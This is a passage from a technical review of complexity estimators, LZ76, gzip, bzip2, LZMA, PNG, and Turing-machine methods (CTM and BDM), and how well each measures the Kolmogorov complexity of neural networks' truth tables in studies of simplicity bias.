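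Seven bits per phrase can also be too few. To rebuild a string, a decoder needs the starting position and length of each copy. A simple code would use 7 bits for each of these numbers, or 14 bits per phrase. Erturk and colleagues justify the score m log2 n by noting that a phrase takes on the order of log n bits, but 2 log2 n bits is also on the order of log n.

At 14 bits per phrase, a description is shorter than the original 128 bits only if it has nine phrases or fewer, which corresponds to a K_LZ of about 63 or less. The copying functions in the previous section score 21 and 28, so they do have short descriptions, not counting the fixed length of the decoder. Majority, at 70, and parity, at 91, are above the cutoff. A more compact code could raise the cutoff somewhat, but a K_LZ of 91 does not by itself imply that a 91-bit description exists.

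K_LZ is therefore better suited to ranking strings than to measuring their complexity in bits. Tests of simplicity bias allow for this by fitting the scale. Dingle and colleagues use an upper bound on probability that is proportional to 2^(−a × complexity estimate), where a is a constant. They estimate a as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest complexity estimate. For seven-input functions, taking the highest observed score as the largest estimate gives a = 128/179 ≈ 0.72.

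One point of K_LZ then counts as about 0.72 bits. The previous section compared two equally probable XOR functions whose scores differ by 21 points. On this scale, that artefact shrinks from a factor of two million in probability to about 33,000, which is still large.

A single constant corrects the scale only on average. With an ideal measure, about half of all strings would have the maximum value. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that K_LZ instead stretches out the values of the most complex strings, but they consider this unimportant for their main results, which mostly concern less complex functions.

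### The entropy-rate theorem

The mathematical case for LZ76 rests on a theorem that Ziv proved in 1978 about strings from a random source. The source's entropy rate, h, is the average amount of new information in each symbol once all the earlier ones are known. A fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has a rate of about 0.47 because its tosses are easier to predict.

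The theorem requires the source to be stationary, which means that its statistics do not change along the string. It must also be ergodic, which means that any single long output reveals those statistics. Under these conditions, with probability 1,

m ÷ (n/log2 n) → h as n → ∞.

For these sources, the expected Kolmogorov complexity per symbol, K(x)/n, also approaches h. LZ76 and Kolmogorov complexity therefore give the same information per symbol in the limit, which Valle Pérez and colleagues cite as one reason for using K_LZ. LZ78 has a similar guarantee. In the version given in *Sequence space coverage, entropy of genomes*, the code length m log2 m divided by n does not exceed the entropy rate in the limit.

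A limit reveals little about strings of 128 bits. Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues (2013), in *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size*, examine the bound behind it. For a binary string of length n, Lempel and Ziv proved that

m < n ÷ ((1 − ε) log2 n), where ε = 2(1 + log2 log2(2n)) ÷ log2 n.

The bound applies only when ε is below 1, which first happens at about n = 360. For n = 128, ε is 8/7. At n = 512, the bound still allows more than 1,400 phrases in a string of only 512 symbols. Estevez-Rams and colleagues point out that ε falls to 0.1 only when n reaches about 4 × 10^50.

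Estimates from real strings converge much faster than this bound suggests. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues compared LZ76 estimates with the known entropy rates of three simple random sources, varying each source's settings. The estimates followed the general trend at 256 symbols and nearly matched the true curves above 1,000. However, they rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the match supports using LZ76 to rank strings of a few hundred symbols, but not treating its values as exact rates.

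The theorem also assumes that the string is the start of an endless output from a stationary source, and truth tables do not fit this assumption. In the string for the majority of seven inputs, the first half contains 22 ones and the second half 42, because all inputs in the second half begin with a 1. The statistics change along the string, so it does not look like the output of a stationary source. Drawing a network's weights at random makes the truth table random, but each draw produces a complete 128-bit string, not the start of an endless one. *Information processing in the LGN*, a study of nerve cells, also cautions that Lempel-Ziv estimates of the entropy rate are reliable only under restrictive conditions on the data.

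Even for very long strings, the theorem would not rank the simple functions that researchers studying simplicity bias want to compare. The truth tables of a constant function, a copying function and parity all have phrase counts that grow far more slowly than n/log2 n, so their normalized scores all approach 0.

### Simple strings with high scores

LZ76 lowers a string's score only when the string repeats earlier text exactly. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the first n digits is at most about log2 n bits plus a constant. But every short pattern of digits seems to occur about as often in π as in coin tosses, so the digits contain no longer repeats than a random string does. Estevez-Rams and colleagues computed LZ76 counts for π, the square root of 2 and the golden ratio, and found them indistinguishable from the counts for random strings.

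This does not contradict Ziv's theorem, which holds with probability 1. A fair coin produces any particular infinite sequence with probability 0, so the theorem's conclusion can be false for that sequence.

The same weakness affects functions that networks can compute. Let w be the 64-bit truth table of a randomly chosen function of six inputs. If we add a seventh input, placed first, and ignore it, the new truth table is w followed by w, and LZ76 can copy almost the entire second half in one phrase. If we instead take the XOR of the old function and the new input, the truth table is w followed by w with every bit flipped. The Kolmogorov complexities of the two strings differ by at most the length of a short instruction to flip the bits. But LZ76 cannot copy and flip, so it typically needs about as many phrases for the flipped half as it would for unrelated random bits.

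Aragón-Pérez and colleagues demonstrate this limitation with long strings from one of their random sources. They used LZ76 to estimate how much information each string shared with its bit-flipped copy. For nearly all settings of the source, the estimated shared information was almost none, although a three-line program converts one string into the other.

Some simple strings score even higher than random ones. Estevez-Rams and colleagues give a procedure for building them. Go through all strings of length one, then length two, then length three and so on, and append each one only if it would form a new LZ76 phrase. This produces the 39-bit string

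0|1|00|11|000|101|0000|0111|1011|00100|01011|01110,

which has 12 phrases, whereas 39/log2 39 is only about 7.4. Read backwards it has 11, so K_LZ is about 61, far above the string's length. A fixed program can print a string of this kind at any length once it knows where to stop, so the complexity of these strings grows only logarithmically.

Estevez-Rams and colleagues compared such strings with random ones of up to a million symbols. The random strings had fewer phrases on average at almost every length, so the highest LZ76 scores do not identify the most random strings. Nunes and colleagues found that adding noise could even lower the score. When they flipped 6 per cent of the symbols at random, the phrase count fell to about 89 per cent of its original value, although the changes almost certainly made the strings harder to describe.

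Estevez-Rams and colleagues also proposed dividing a string's phrase count by the count for one of these constructed strings of the same length. This is meant to keep the normalized score between 0 and 1, whereas dividing by n/log2 n, or by the count for a random string, can give values above 1. But Nunes and colleagues found slightly different counts at the same length when they tested the candidate phrases in different orders, so some of the constructed strings must fall short of the maximum, and the upper limit of 1 is only approximate. Erturk and colleagues state that the exact maximum is unknown.

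Functions that networks produce can also have structure despite high LZ scores. Valle Pérez and colleagues took target functions from randomly weighted networks and trained other networks to learn them. The trained networks predicted unseen outputs better than random guessing, even for some targets with the highest LZ scores. For functions chosen uniformly at random, they did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse, so two functions with the same high score can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that the networks' bias reflects a stronger notion of simplicity than LZ complexity captures.

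### Why network studies use LZ76

Network studies took K_LZ from research on other systems. Dingle and colleagues used it to study simplicity bias in several systems, including RNA folding, a model of biological clocks and a model of financial trading. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the same probability bound to neural networks and kept the same estimator, and Mingard and colleagues followed them. All three groups report that other complexity measures give similar overall results, and say that there is nothing fundamental about the choice of LZ76.

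The estimator also has no settings to adjust and adds no file header, which could take up more space than a 128-bit string. It is fast enough to score millions of functions, and it gives the simplest ones very low scores, whereas LZ78 scores start at 64.

Mingard and colleagues add that LZ76 "is thought to work better" than other compression-based measures on shorter strings, citing Amigó and colleagues (2004) and Lesne and colleagues (2009). According to *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences*, Amigó's group found that LZ76 matched the entropy rate of recorded nerve impulses, while LZ78 was markedly biased. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues credit Lesne's group with showing that LZ76 approximates entropy rates well even for relatively short sequences.

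These findings favour LZ76 over LZ78 for estimating the entropy rate of a random source. They do not show how well LZ76 approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of a 128-bit truth table, which is one fixed string and has no entropy rate. *Complexity-entropy analysis at different levels of organisation in written language* claims more broadly that LZ76 is mathematically sounder for short strings than estimates from compression software, but it presents this as background and does not test it.

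K_LZ can also be inaccurate for very short strings. Mingard and colleagues report that its distortions are larger for functions of four and five inputs, whose truth tables have 16 and 32 bits. Wadhwa and colleagues used 32-bit strings to compare transformers. At that length, the truth table of the five-input parity function has nine phrases in each direction, so its K_LZ is 45, well above the 32 bits needed to write the table out.

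## File compressors as estimators: gzip, bzip2, LZMA and PNG

Unlike an LZ76 phrase count, a compressed file is a description of the string. But compressors were designed for files of thousands or millions of bytes, which distorts the scores of short strings.

### How the four compressors work

Gzip, zip and PNG use DEFLATE, which compresses bytes (groups of eight bits) in two stages. The first stage replaces repeated byte sequences with instructions to copy earlier ones. *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) allows copies of 3 to 258 bytes, starting up to 32,768 bytes (32 KB) back. The second stage writes these instructions and the remaining bytes in a Huffman code, which gives common items shorter bit patterns. The encoder can use the format's fixed code or store one suited to the data, which takes extra space. DEFLATE misses repeats that are shorter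 than three bytes, lie more than 32 KB apart or start at different positions within a byte.

The second program, bzip2, lists every rotation of a block of text, sorts the rotations alphabetically and keeps the last column. Each symbol in that column comes just before the text at the start of its row, so symbols that precede similar text end up together. Cebrián Ramos (2007), in *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification*, gives the example "drdobbsdrdobbs", whose last column is "oobbrrssddddbb". The next step, move-to-front coding, replaces each symbol with its position in a list and then moves that symbol to the front, so an immediate repeat becomes 0. The example's last column becomes 20103040400030, and a Huffman code can give the eight zeros a short pattern. A decoder can reverse all the steps. By default, bzip2 processes blocks of 900 KB separately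 and misses any repetition between blocks.

LZMA, the method behind 7-Zip, copies earlier text as DEFLATE does, but its dictionary can hold several megabytes. It also replaces Huffman coding with range coding, which narrows an interval of numbers in proportion to the probability of each successive bit, then outputs one number from the final interval. An input bit with probability 0.9 adds about 0.15 bits to the output, whereas a Huffman code uses at least one bit for every item. LZMA estimates the probabilities as it processes the data, so this advantage is small on short strings.

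PNG is an image format that filters each row of an image before applying DEFLATE. A filter replaces each byte with its difference from a prediction based on neighbouring bytes. If the prediction is the byte to the left, the row 10, 12, 14, 16 becomes 10, 2, 2, 2. PNG can therefore compress gradual trends that gzip can't, because the original numbers never repeat. Filtering suits grids of grey levels, like the pictures of network outputs in *Neural Redshift*. It helps much less with truth tables, because the filters subtract whole bytes and each byte holds eight separate outputs.

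### A 128-bit truth table in a gzip file

A seven-input truth table takes up 16 bytes. *GZIP file format specification version 4.3* (Deutsch, 1996) requires a 10-byte header and an 8-byte trailer, so a gzip file uses 18 bytes, more than the whole table, before it stores any data. According to Tribblix's manual page *bzip2(1)*, bzip2 has a constant overhead of about 50 bytes, and files under about 100 bytes tend to grow when compressed.

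A gzip file can also contain the original file's name. If it does, a table saved as "function_10" scores 8 bits higher than the same table saved as "function_9". Passing the data to gzip without a named file avoids this.

The sizes below are the smallest that DEFLATE's fixed Huffman code allows, and gzip itself may need a byte or two more. For the constant function, the code uses 3 bits to open the block, 8 to encode a zero byte, 13 to copy that byte 15 times and 7 to close the block. The total is 31 bits, which rounds up to 4 bytes.

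| Function of seven inputs | DEFLATE data (bytes) | gzip file (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 4 | 22 |
| Parity of the last three inputs | 4 | 22 |
| Parity of the first three inputs | 11 | 29 |
| Parity of all seven inputs | 13 | 31 |
| Majority of all seven inputs | 15 | 33 |
| Typical coin-toss function | 18 to 20 | 36 to 38 |

Parity of the last three inputs gets the same score as the constant function because its pattern of eight outputs fills one byte, which repeats 16 times. All 256 functions that depend only on the last three inputs get this score. Parity of the first three inputs is the same function with its inputs relabelled, but its data take nearly three times as many bytes. Majority scores higher than parity of all seven inputs, but its K_LZ is lower, at 70 compared with 91 for parity.

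The scores are also coarse. The compressed data for any 128-bit table take up 4 to 20 bytes, so all 2^128 functions share at most 17 sizes. The fixed code also uses 9 bits for byte values of 144 or more and 8 bits for lower ones, so swapping every 0 and 1 in a table can change its compressed size by up to two bytes, although the two functions are almost equally complex.

Storing each output as a character, "0" or "1", removes the alignment problem because copies can then start at any output. But this expands the table eightfold, to 128 bytes, and Huffman coding cannot completely undo the expansion. The code needs a third pattern to mark the end of the data, so only one digit can have a one-bit pattern and the other needs two bits. If gzip wrote each digit separately for a coin-toss table with 64 of each digit, the digits would take 64 + 128 = 192 bits, plus the space to describe the code.

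Subtracting a baseline removes the constant overhead. Ruffini recommends using one compressor for all conditions and comparing the results with a baseline condition. An empty gzip file takes 20 bytes, so subtracting 20 from each score leaves 2 bytes for the constant function and 16 to 18 for a coin-toss function. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the 7-byte gap between the two three-input parities.

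### Many functions in one file

Another way to reduce the overhead is to put many truth tables in one file. A thousand seven-input tables fill 16,000 bytes, and gzip's 18 bytes of header and trailer add only 0.144 bits per table. But the compressed file's size measures the complexity of the whole collection, which depends on how much the functions have in common.

In an extreme case, the file might contain the same coin-toss function a thousand times. DEFLATE would write its 16 bytes once and then copy them in stretches of up to 258 bytes. The gzip file would take about 153 bytes, or 1.2 bits per function, although the function has a complexity near 128 bits. Random networks often produce the same function repeatedly, so a small file could mean either that they produce simple functions or that they produce a few complex functions many times.

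Removing duplicates helps, but different functions can still share bytes. The order of the functions in the file also matters, because gzip can copy only from the previous 2,048 tables. A combined file is therefore better for comparing two groups of networks that have equal numbers of distinct functions than for scoring individual functions.

A researcher could score one function by compressing a fixed reference collection with and without the function, then subtracting the two sizes. The difference estimates the function's complexity given the collection, still rounded to whole bytes.

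### Windows, blocks and repeated data

Overhead hardly matters for long strings, but the limited memory of compressors does. Most of the evidence comes from work on the normalized compression distance (NCD), which uses compression to measure how different two files are. Suppose two files x and y compress to sizes s and L, where s is no larger than L, and the joined file xy compresses to size J. Then

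NCD(x, y) = (J − s) ÷ L.

The normalized compression distance (NCD) is near 0 if, once one file is compressed, the other adds almost nothing to the compressed size, and near 1 if the first file does not help compress the second. Comparing a file with itself tests the compressor, because K(xx) exceeds K(x) by at most a constant. NCD(x, x) should therefore be close to 0 when x has a substantial compressed size.

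Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente (2005), in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance*, found that common compressors can fail this test, especially when the data exceed their window. In his later thesis, Cebrián Ramos used bzip2 to compress the opening parts of standard test files. The distance from a file to itself was 0.2 to 0.3 when two copies fitted in one block, and as high as 0.9 when they did not. Even within one block the distance is not 0, because each symbol of the second copy still takes about one bit to encode after sorting. Hurwitz and colleagues report that the distance for gzip rises towards 1 once the data exceed its 32 KB window.

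The same failure can affect a network's truth table. Suppose a function of 20 inputs ignores the first one and is otherwise random. Its packed table takes 131,072 bytes, and the second half repeats the first. The halves start 65,536 bytes apart, which is too far for gzip to copy one from the other, so it hardly shortens the table. If the function ignores the last input instead, each output appears twice in a row, so each byte has only 16 possible values and Huffman coding cuts the table to about half its size. Relabelling the inputs therefore changes the score by a factor of about two, even though the table is far longer than 128 bits.

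Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, repeated the self-comparison test on files of up to 51 MB. All the compressors she tried failed it, including LZMA, whose error jumped at around 8 MB. She then used NCD to sort 500 Android malware samples into four families, using one example of each family. Accuracy was 59.7 per cent with LZMA and 29.8 per cent with bzip2, which is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On files under 200 KB, accuracy was 75.9 per cent with LZMA and 89.7 per cent with bzip2. The best compressor therefore depends on the length of the data, so a ranking from one set of files may not hold for another.

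### Agreement between compressors

A common check is to repeat a measurement with several compressors. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) did this for 19 image datasets in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, which studies how dataset complexity affects the detection of AI-generated images. They joined the images in each dataset into a single PNG file and divided its size by the size of the raw data. They ranked the datasets by this ratio and compared the ranking with those from zip, bzip2, zstd and NumPy's npz format. The Spearman correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings are identical, were about 0.80 to 0.95.

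This shows that the ranking does not depend heavily on the details of the PNG format. But the datasets ranged from centred handwritten digits to varied colour photographs, so many of the differences between them were large. The compressors are also closely related. Zip and compressed npz files normally use DEFLATE, as PNG does, and zstd also copies earlier text. Only bzip2 works very differently. All five would also miss the pattern in pseudorandom noise, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of the scores is close to Kolmogorov complexity.

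The compressor also cannot use everything the images have in common, even when they are joined. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 bytes, so if the images are stacked vertically, DEFLATE can copy only from about the last ten images.

Compressors can give very different estimates for individual strings. The addition and multiplication tables modulo 113 contain the remainders after dividing x + y or x × y by 113. With x and y from 0 to 112 and one byte per entry, each table takes up 12,769 bytes, but a very short program can generate it. Each row of the addition table is the previous row shifted by one place, so DEFLATE needs one copy and one new byte per row, or about 520 bytes in total. In the multiplication table, no three consecutive entries occur twice after the opening run of zeros, so DEFLATE has nothing more to copy and needs about 10,900 bytes, almost as many as for a table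 of random entries.

PNG can detect the pattern in the multiplication table, because subtracting each entry's left neighbour leaves only two different values per row after the first entry. bzip2 also compresses the table well, because its sorting step produces a sequence that repeatedly counts down through the values. Each new entry is then usually second to last in the move-to-front list, so one number makes up most of the output. With gzip alone, a network that had learned multiplication perfectly would appear to compute a nearly random function.

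### Compressing weights instead of outputs

The network studies in the earlier sections scored outputs by counting phrases or dictionary entries, not by measuring compressed files. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used a file compressor in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, but they applied it to the networks' weights. They were studying grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new examples right. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, showing them 20 or 30 per cent of the equations for each operation.

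Running bzip2 on the raw weights revealed almost nothing, since the compressed size barely changed during training. DeMoss and colleagues attribute this to random detail left over from the initial weights and the training process, which takes up most of the file. They therefore simplified each network before compressing it:

1. Replace each layer's weight matrix with a simpler approximation, if storing the approximation takes fewer numbers.
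2. Round the numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. Reject the result if the network's loss, its average error score, has changed by more than a set tolerance.
4. Compress what remains with bzip2, and search for the settings that give the smallest file.

Combining rounding with matrix approximations produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than simple compression did. In networks trained with regularization, which discourages complicated weights, the compressed size rose during memorization and fell as the networks began to generalize. Networks without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size stayed high. The rise and fall also appeared with other tolerances. Rounding alone gave sizes about twice as large as the combined method, and in some of the networks the rise and fall did not appear.

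The final sizes are small partly because of the training method. The regularizer added noise to the weights and penalized matrices that are hard to approximate, which encouraged the features that the compression procedure exploits. The tolerance is also loose, since the main results allow the loss to change by 1. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise from 0 to 1 means that the typical probability the network assigns to the correct answer falls from 100 per cent to about 37 per cent. The compressed file therefore describes a network that performs similarly on the training data but may not compute the same function.

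Compressing the outputs would not measure how complicated a network's weights are. Every network that has learned multiplication perfectly produces the same table of outputs, so any estimator gives all of them the same score.

### When a file compressor is defensible

A file compressor is a reasonable choice when the string is long enough to make the overhead negligible and short enough for the compressor to use all of it. For packed truth tables, gzip's header and trailer fall below 1 per cent of the uncompressed size at 14 inputs, and the whole table fits in the 32 KB window up to 18 inputs. Storing one character per output lowers that upper limit to 15. For bzip2, the range is about 16 to 22 inputs, and seven-input tables are far too short for either program.

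Within these ranges, the strings should have the same length and serialization. It also helps to compress a coin-toss string, which shows what score to expect when there is no pattern, and a few relabelled versions of the same function, which show how much the input order can change the score. Differences between networks that are smaller than this change are not good evidence that one function is simpler.

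Several compressors help most when they work in different ways and the researcher keeps the smallest result for each string. That result, plus two bits to identify which of the four compressors produced it and the length of the decoders, is still an upper bound on the string's Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, the multiplication table counts as simple even though gzip barely compresses it.

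## Estimates from small Turing machines: the coding theorem and block decomposition methods

A gzip file of a 12-bit string is almost all overhead, so some researchers look up the complexity of such short strings in a precomputed table. They fill the table by running trillions of tiny programs and counting how often each string comes out, a procedure called the coding theorem method (CTM). The block decomposition method (BDM) uses the same table to estimate the complexity of longer strings, such as truth tables.

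### Counting the outputs of small machines

Levin's coding theorem relates a string's complexity to the probability that a random program outputs it. The coding theorem method (CTM) uses this relation to estimate a string's complexity from its observed output frequency.

The programs are Turing machines, each with a head that moves along an unlimited tape of cells containing 0 or 1. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A machine with five states and two symbols needs an instruction for each of the ten combinations of state and symbol. There are 22 possible instructions for each combination: 20 that write a symbol, move left or right and go to one of the five states, and two that write a symbol and halt. There are therefore 22^10 such machines, about 26.6 trillion.

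Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, built the standard table from these machines. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Start every machine on a blank tape, once with 0 as the blank symbol and once with 1.
2. When a machine halts, take the stretch of tape that its head visited as the output.
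3. Divide the number of halting runs that output the string s by the number of all halting runs. This gives the frequency D(s).
4. Set CTM(s) = −log2 D(s).

The string 1 accounts for 17.5 per cent of the outputs, so its CTM value is 2.51. The string 000 accounts for 2.37 per cent and has a value of 5.40.

A Boolean function of two inputs has a four-bit truth table, so a researcher can look it up directly. The published ranking starts with the two constant functions. AND (0001) and three similar functions come next, and XOR (0110) and its opposite come last. Copying the second input (0101) comes before copying the first (0011), so the ranking depends on the order of the inputs.

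Some machines never halt, and no algorithm can identify all of them. A four-state machine that is still running after 107 steps will never halt, so running each machine for that long is enough to find all those that do. When Soler-Toscano and colleagues built the five-state table, nobody had yet proved a limit for five states, but they knew of a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. They stopped every machine after 500 steps. They also skipped machines with no halting instruction, and stopped early those that were running off along the tape in one direction or repeating a two-step loop. Symmetries, such as that between a machine and its mirror image, reduced the search to about 9.7 trillion machines. The search took 18 days on 25 processors.

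To check the cutoff, they ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps. Only 50 halted after step 500. At that rate, the full search missed about 40,000 machines, which is negligible for common strings. They also fitted an exponential curve to the halting times, which puts the share of machines that halt after step 500 at about 6 × 10^−173. This estimate is wrong, because if it were right, a sample of any feasible size would have contained no such machines, and theirs contained 50.

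### Why the tables stop near 12 bits

The five-state machines output 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 4,096 strings of 12 bits. Only about half of the strings of 13 to 15 bits appear. The four-state machines output every string of up to eight bits. A sixth state would multiply the number of machines by about 3,600, and the same search would take thousands of processor-years.

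The highest CTM values in the table are based on very few machines. The published frequencies imply about 14 trillion halting runs, and a CTM value of 37.48, close to the highest for any 12-bit string, corresponds to only 72 of them. Renaming the four states other than the starting state gives 24 versions of the same machine, so the 72 runs may come from only three distinct machines. One more distinct machine would have lowered the value to 37.06. Soler-Toscano and colleagues warn that the values of the rarest 12-bit strings are probably unstable.

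CTM values are also too high to be sensible program lengths. Erturk and colleagues give a range of about 25.6 to 37.5 for 12-bit strings, more than twice the strings' length. Soler-Toscano and colleagues explain that a machine has to encode when to stop as well as what to write, and suggest subtracting a constant from every value. The subtraction does not affect the ranking of individual strings, but it does matter when BDM adds several values together.

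### Scoring longer strings in blocks

BDM cuts a long string into blocks that the table covers, usually of 12 bits. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, define it as

BDM(x) = the sum, over the distinct blocks b of x, of CTM(b) + log2 n(b),

where n(b) is the number of times b occurs. The idea is that one short program prints each distinct block, and that recording how often to print it takes about log2 n(b) bits.

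A 128-bit truth table contains ten blocks of 12 bits, with eight bits left over. In the table 0101…, all ten blocks are 010101010101, which has a CTM value of 26.99, so the table's BDM score is 26.99 + log2 10 ≈ 30.3. A typical coin-toss function has ten different blocks and scores at least 256, twice the length of its truth table.

For 200-bit strings, Erturk and colleagues report values from 29.61 to about 577. Strings that repeat the simplest block 16 times have the lowest value, since 25.61 + log2 16 = 29.61. Each repeat adds at most about one bit, while each new block adds at least 25.6 bits. The number of distinct blocks therefore almost determines the value, and Erturk and colleagues found that it accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in a sample of 10,000 strings.

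In the sliding-window form, the window moves one bit at a time, so the blocks overlap and a 128-bit string has 117 of them instead of ten. Zenil and colleagues work through an 18-bit string of alternating zeros and ones. The block 010101010101 occurs four times and 101010101010 three times, which gives 2 × 26.99 + log2 4 + log2 3 ≈ 57.57. They acknowledge that overlapping blocks lead to systematic overestimates, but expect the ranking of strings to stay mostly the same.

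Non-overlapping blocks have a different weakness, which is that the score does not depend on their order. This causes large errors for long strings. The truth table of a 20-input function has about a million bits and 87,381 blocks, but there are only 4,096 possible blocks. Even if all of them appear equally often, the score cannot exceed about 172,000, although most functions of this size have a complexity of about a million bits. BDM therefore greatly underestimates the complexity of random strings of this length, even though it greatly overestimates that of random 128-bit strings.

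Zenil and colleagues consider several ways of handling leftover bits: ignoring them, scoring them as a shorter block, padding the string to a multiple of the block length and subtracting the padding's contribution to the score, or joining the end of the string to its beginning and sliding the window around the loop. They show that the resulting errors become negligible for large objects, but in a seven-input truth table the leftover is eight bits, one-sixteenth of the function. The AND of all seven inputs has its only 1 at the end of the table, so if the leftover bits are ignored, it gets the same score as the constant function, about 28.9. The function that outputs 1 only when every input is 0 has its single 1 in the first block and scores at least 54. K_LZ is 17.5 for both this function and AND.

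### Truth tables and block alignment

When inputs are listed in ascending binary order, a function that copies one input bit usually produces a string that repeats with a period of a power of two. Most of these periods do not divide 12, the block length in bits. Periods 2 and 4 do, so every block starts at the same point in the pattern and all the blocks are identical. With period 8, the blocks alternate between 000011110000 and 111100001111. With period 16, the blocks start at four different points in the pattern, giving four distinct blocks.

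| Function of seven inputs | Period | K_LZ | Distinct 12-bit blocks | Distinct 8-bit blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy input 7 | 2 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy input 6 | 4 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy input 5 | 8 | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy input 4 | 16 | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Copy input 3 | 32 | 28 | 6 | 2 |
| Copy input 2 | 64 | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Copy input 1 | none | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Parity of all seven inputs | none | 91 | 4 | 2 |

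Copying the third input has a BDM score of at least 157, more than five times the score for copying the seventh. Yet a randomly initialized network of the usual kind produces both functions equally often. Rescaling BDM so that its largest value is 128 bits, as in the usual tests of simplicity bias, still leaves a gap of about 43 bits, which would correspond to a factor of more than a trillion in probability. The K_LZ scores of the copying functions differ by at most seven points, or about five bits after rescaling.

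Sliding the window makes the problem worse. The string 0101… then has two distinct blocks and scores about 66, while the output string of the function that copies its fourth input has 16 distinct blocks and scores at least 455.

A simple remedy is to use eight-bit blocks, which the CTM table covers completely. They divide the truth table evenly and give every copying function one or two distinct blocks. However, shorter blocks make less use of the Turing machine results. Zenil and colleagues tested this kind of loss by comparing the full CTM values of all 12-bit strings with BDM scores from smaller blocks. The rank correlation was only 0.69 even in the best setting, which used two overlapping blocks of 11 bits.

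The alignment problem may also help explain a mismatch between LZ76 and BDM scores that Erturk and colleagues found in 200-bit strings. Many strings with low LZ76 scores had high BDM scores, but high LZ76 scores with low BDM scores were much less common.

### The case for the method

CTM can distinguish between strings that are too short for other estimators to tell apart. It sorts the 128 strings of seven bits into 31 levels, whereas a file compressor gives nearly all of them the same size. For networks with two or three inputs, whose truth tables have four or eight bits, CTM's table covers every possible function.

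CTM can also detect patterns other than repetition. The string 001101011010 has equal numbers of zeros and ones and looks irregular, but Zenil and colleagues found many small machines that output it. Zenil (2020) later defended the method in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, stressing that each value comes with machines that print the string, which a researcher can inspect. A compressed file gives no comparable account of how the string might have arisen.

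One example from Zenil and colleagues is 011010011001, the start of both the Thue–Morse sequence and the parity function's truth table. Its CTM value is 33.13, below the maximum of about 37.5 but more than halfway up the range for 12-bit strings. CTM therefore has a modest advantage over statistical measures at this length.

BDM does better on the full truth table of parity. The table has only four distinct blocks, so its score lies between 114 and 150, well below the 256 or more of a typical coin-toss function. But most of this reduction comes from repeated blocks, which a purely statistical measure can also count. Parity even gets a lower BDM score than the function that copies the third input.

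Another test used pairs of graphs that should have nearly equal complexity. A planar graph is a network of points and lines that can be drawn without crossings, and a short program can construct its dual graph from it. For 113 such pairs, Zenil and colleagues report rank correlations between the two graphs' scores of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the version of BDM. Compression did worse on this test, but about as well as BDM on a second set of related graphs. Large graphs tend to have large duals, so some of the correlation may reflect size alone.

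### Vitányi's critique and Zenil's reply

Vitányi argues that Levin's theorem does not justify CTM, because the theorem's constant is well over 100 bits. All CTM values for 12-bit strings are below 38, so an error of that size could be larger than any difference in the table.

His second objection concerns the choice of machine. The invariance theorem applies only to universal machines that are also "optimal", meaning that they can imitate any other machine by adding a fixed number of bits to that machine's programs. Vitányi describes a universal machine on which every useful program has to appear twice in a row. This doubles every complexity, so no additive constant can bound the difference. He also points out that the probabilities in a related paper on the method add up to infinity, when the total should be at most 1. He concludes that the approach is "only suggestive and can not be proved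 correct".

The five-state table also differs from algorithmic probability more than its name suggests. It covers only machines of a single size and weights them equally, whereas algorithmic probability covers programs of every length and gives shorter ones more weight. Zenil accepts that CTM is motivated by algorithmic probability but not identical to it. He also states that neither CTM nor BDM proves that the reference machine is optimal, that the constant is controlled or that the rankings are robust.

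His defence is mainly empirical. He argues that machines like Vitányi's are artificial, and that natural choices of machine give similar rankings, especially for frequent strings. He quotes Chaitin, who assessed his doctoral thesis and wrote that the theoretical gap turned out "not to be as serious as was previously assumed".

The comparison between four-state and five-state machines supports this less than it seems to, because much of their agreement comes from heavy overlap between the two sets. Across the 1,832 strings that both sets output, Soler-Toscano and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93, and the two CTM values never differed by more than about five bits. But in more than 60 per cent of five-state machines, at least one state is unreachable because no other state leads to it, so these machines behave exactly like machines with four states or fewer.

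Comparisons between different kinds of machine are more informative. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) compared Turing machines with cellular automata (rows of cells that all update at once according to a local rule) and found similar frequencies for four-bit strings. Zenil reports similar results for tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from one end of a string and add symbols to the other. This is reasonable evidence that which strings rank as simplest does not depend on one arbitrary machine design. The evidence is much weaker for the middle and bottom of the ranking, where Zenil finds less agreement.

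Zenil also replies that the constant is just as much of a problem for compressors, which is only partly right. A compressor's decoder adds the same constant to every score, whereas the constant in Levin's theorem bounds an error that can vary from one string to the next. Compressors' errors also vary, though, because they miss the patterns in strings such as the digits of π. Vitányi assumes that natural data rarely contain such patterns. Zenil objects that these patterns are exactly what distinguishes Kolmogorov complexity from entropy.

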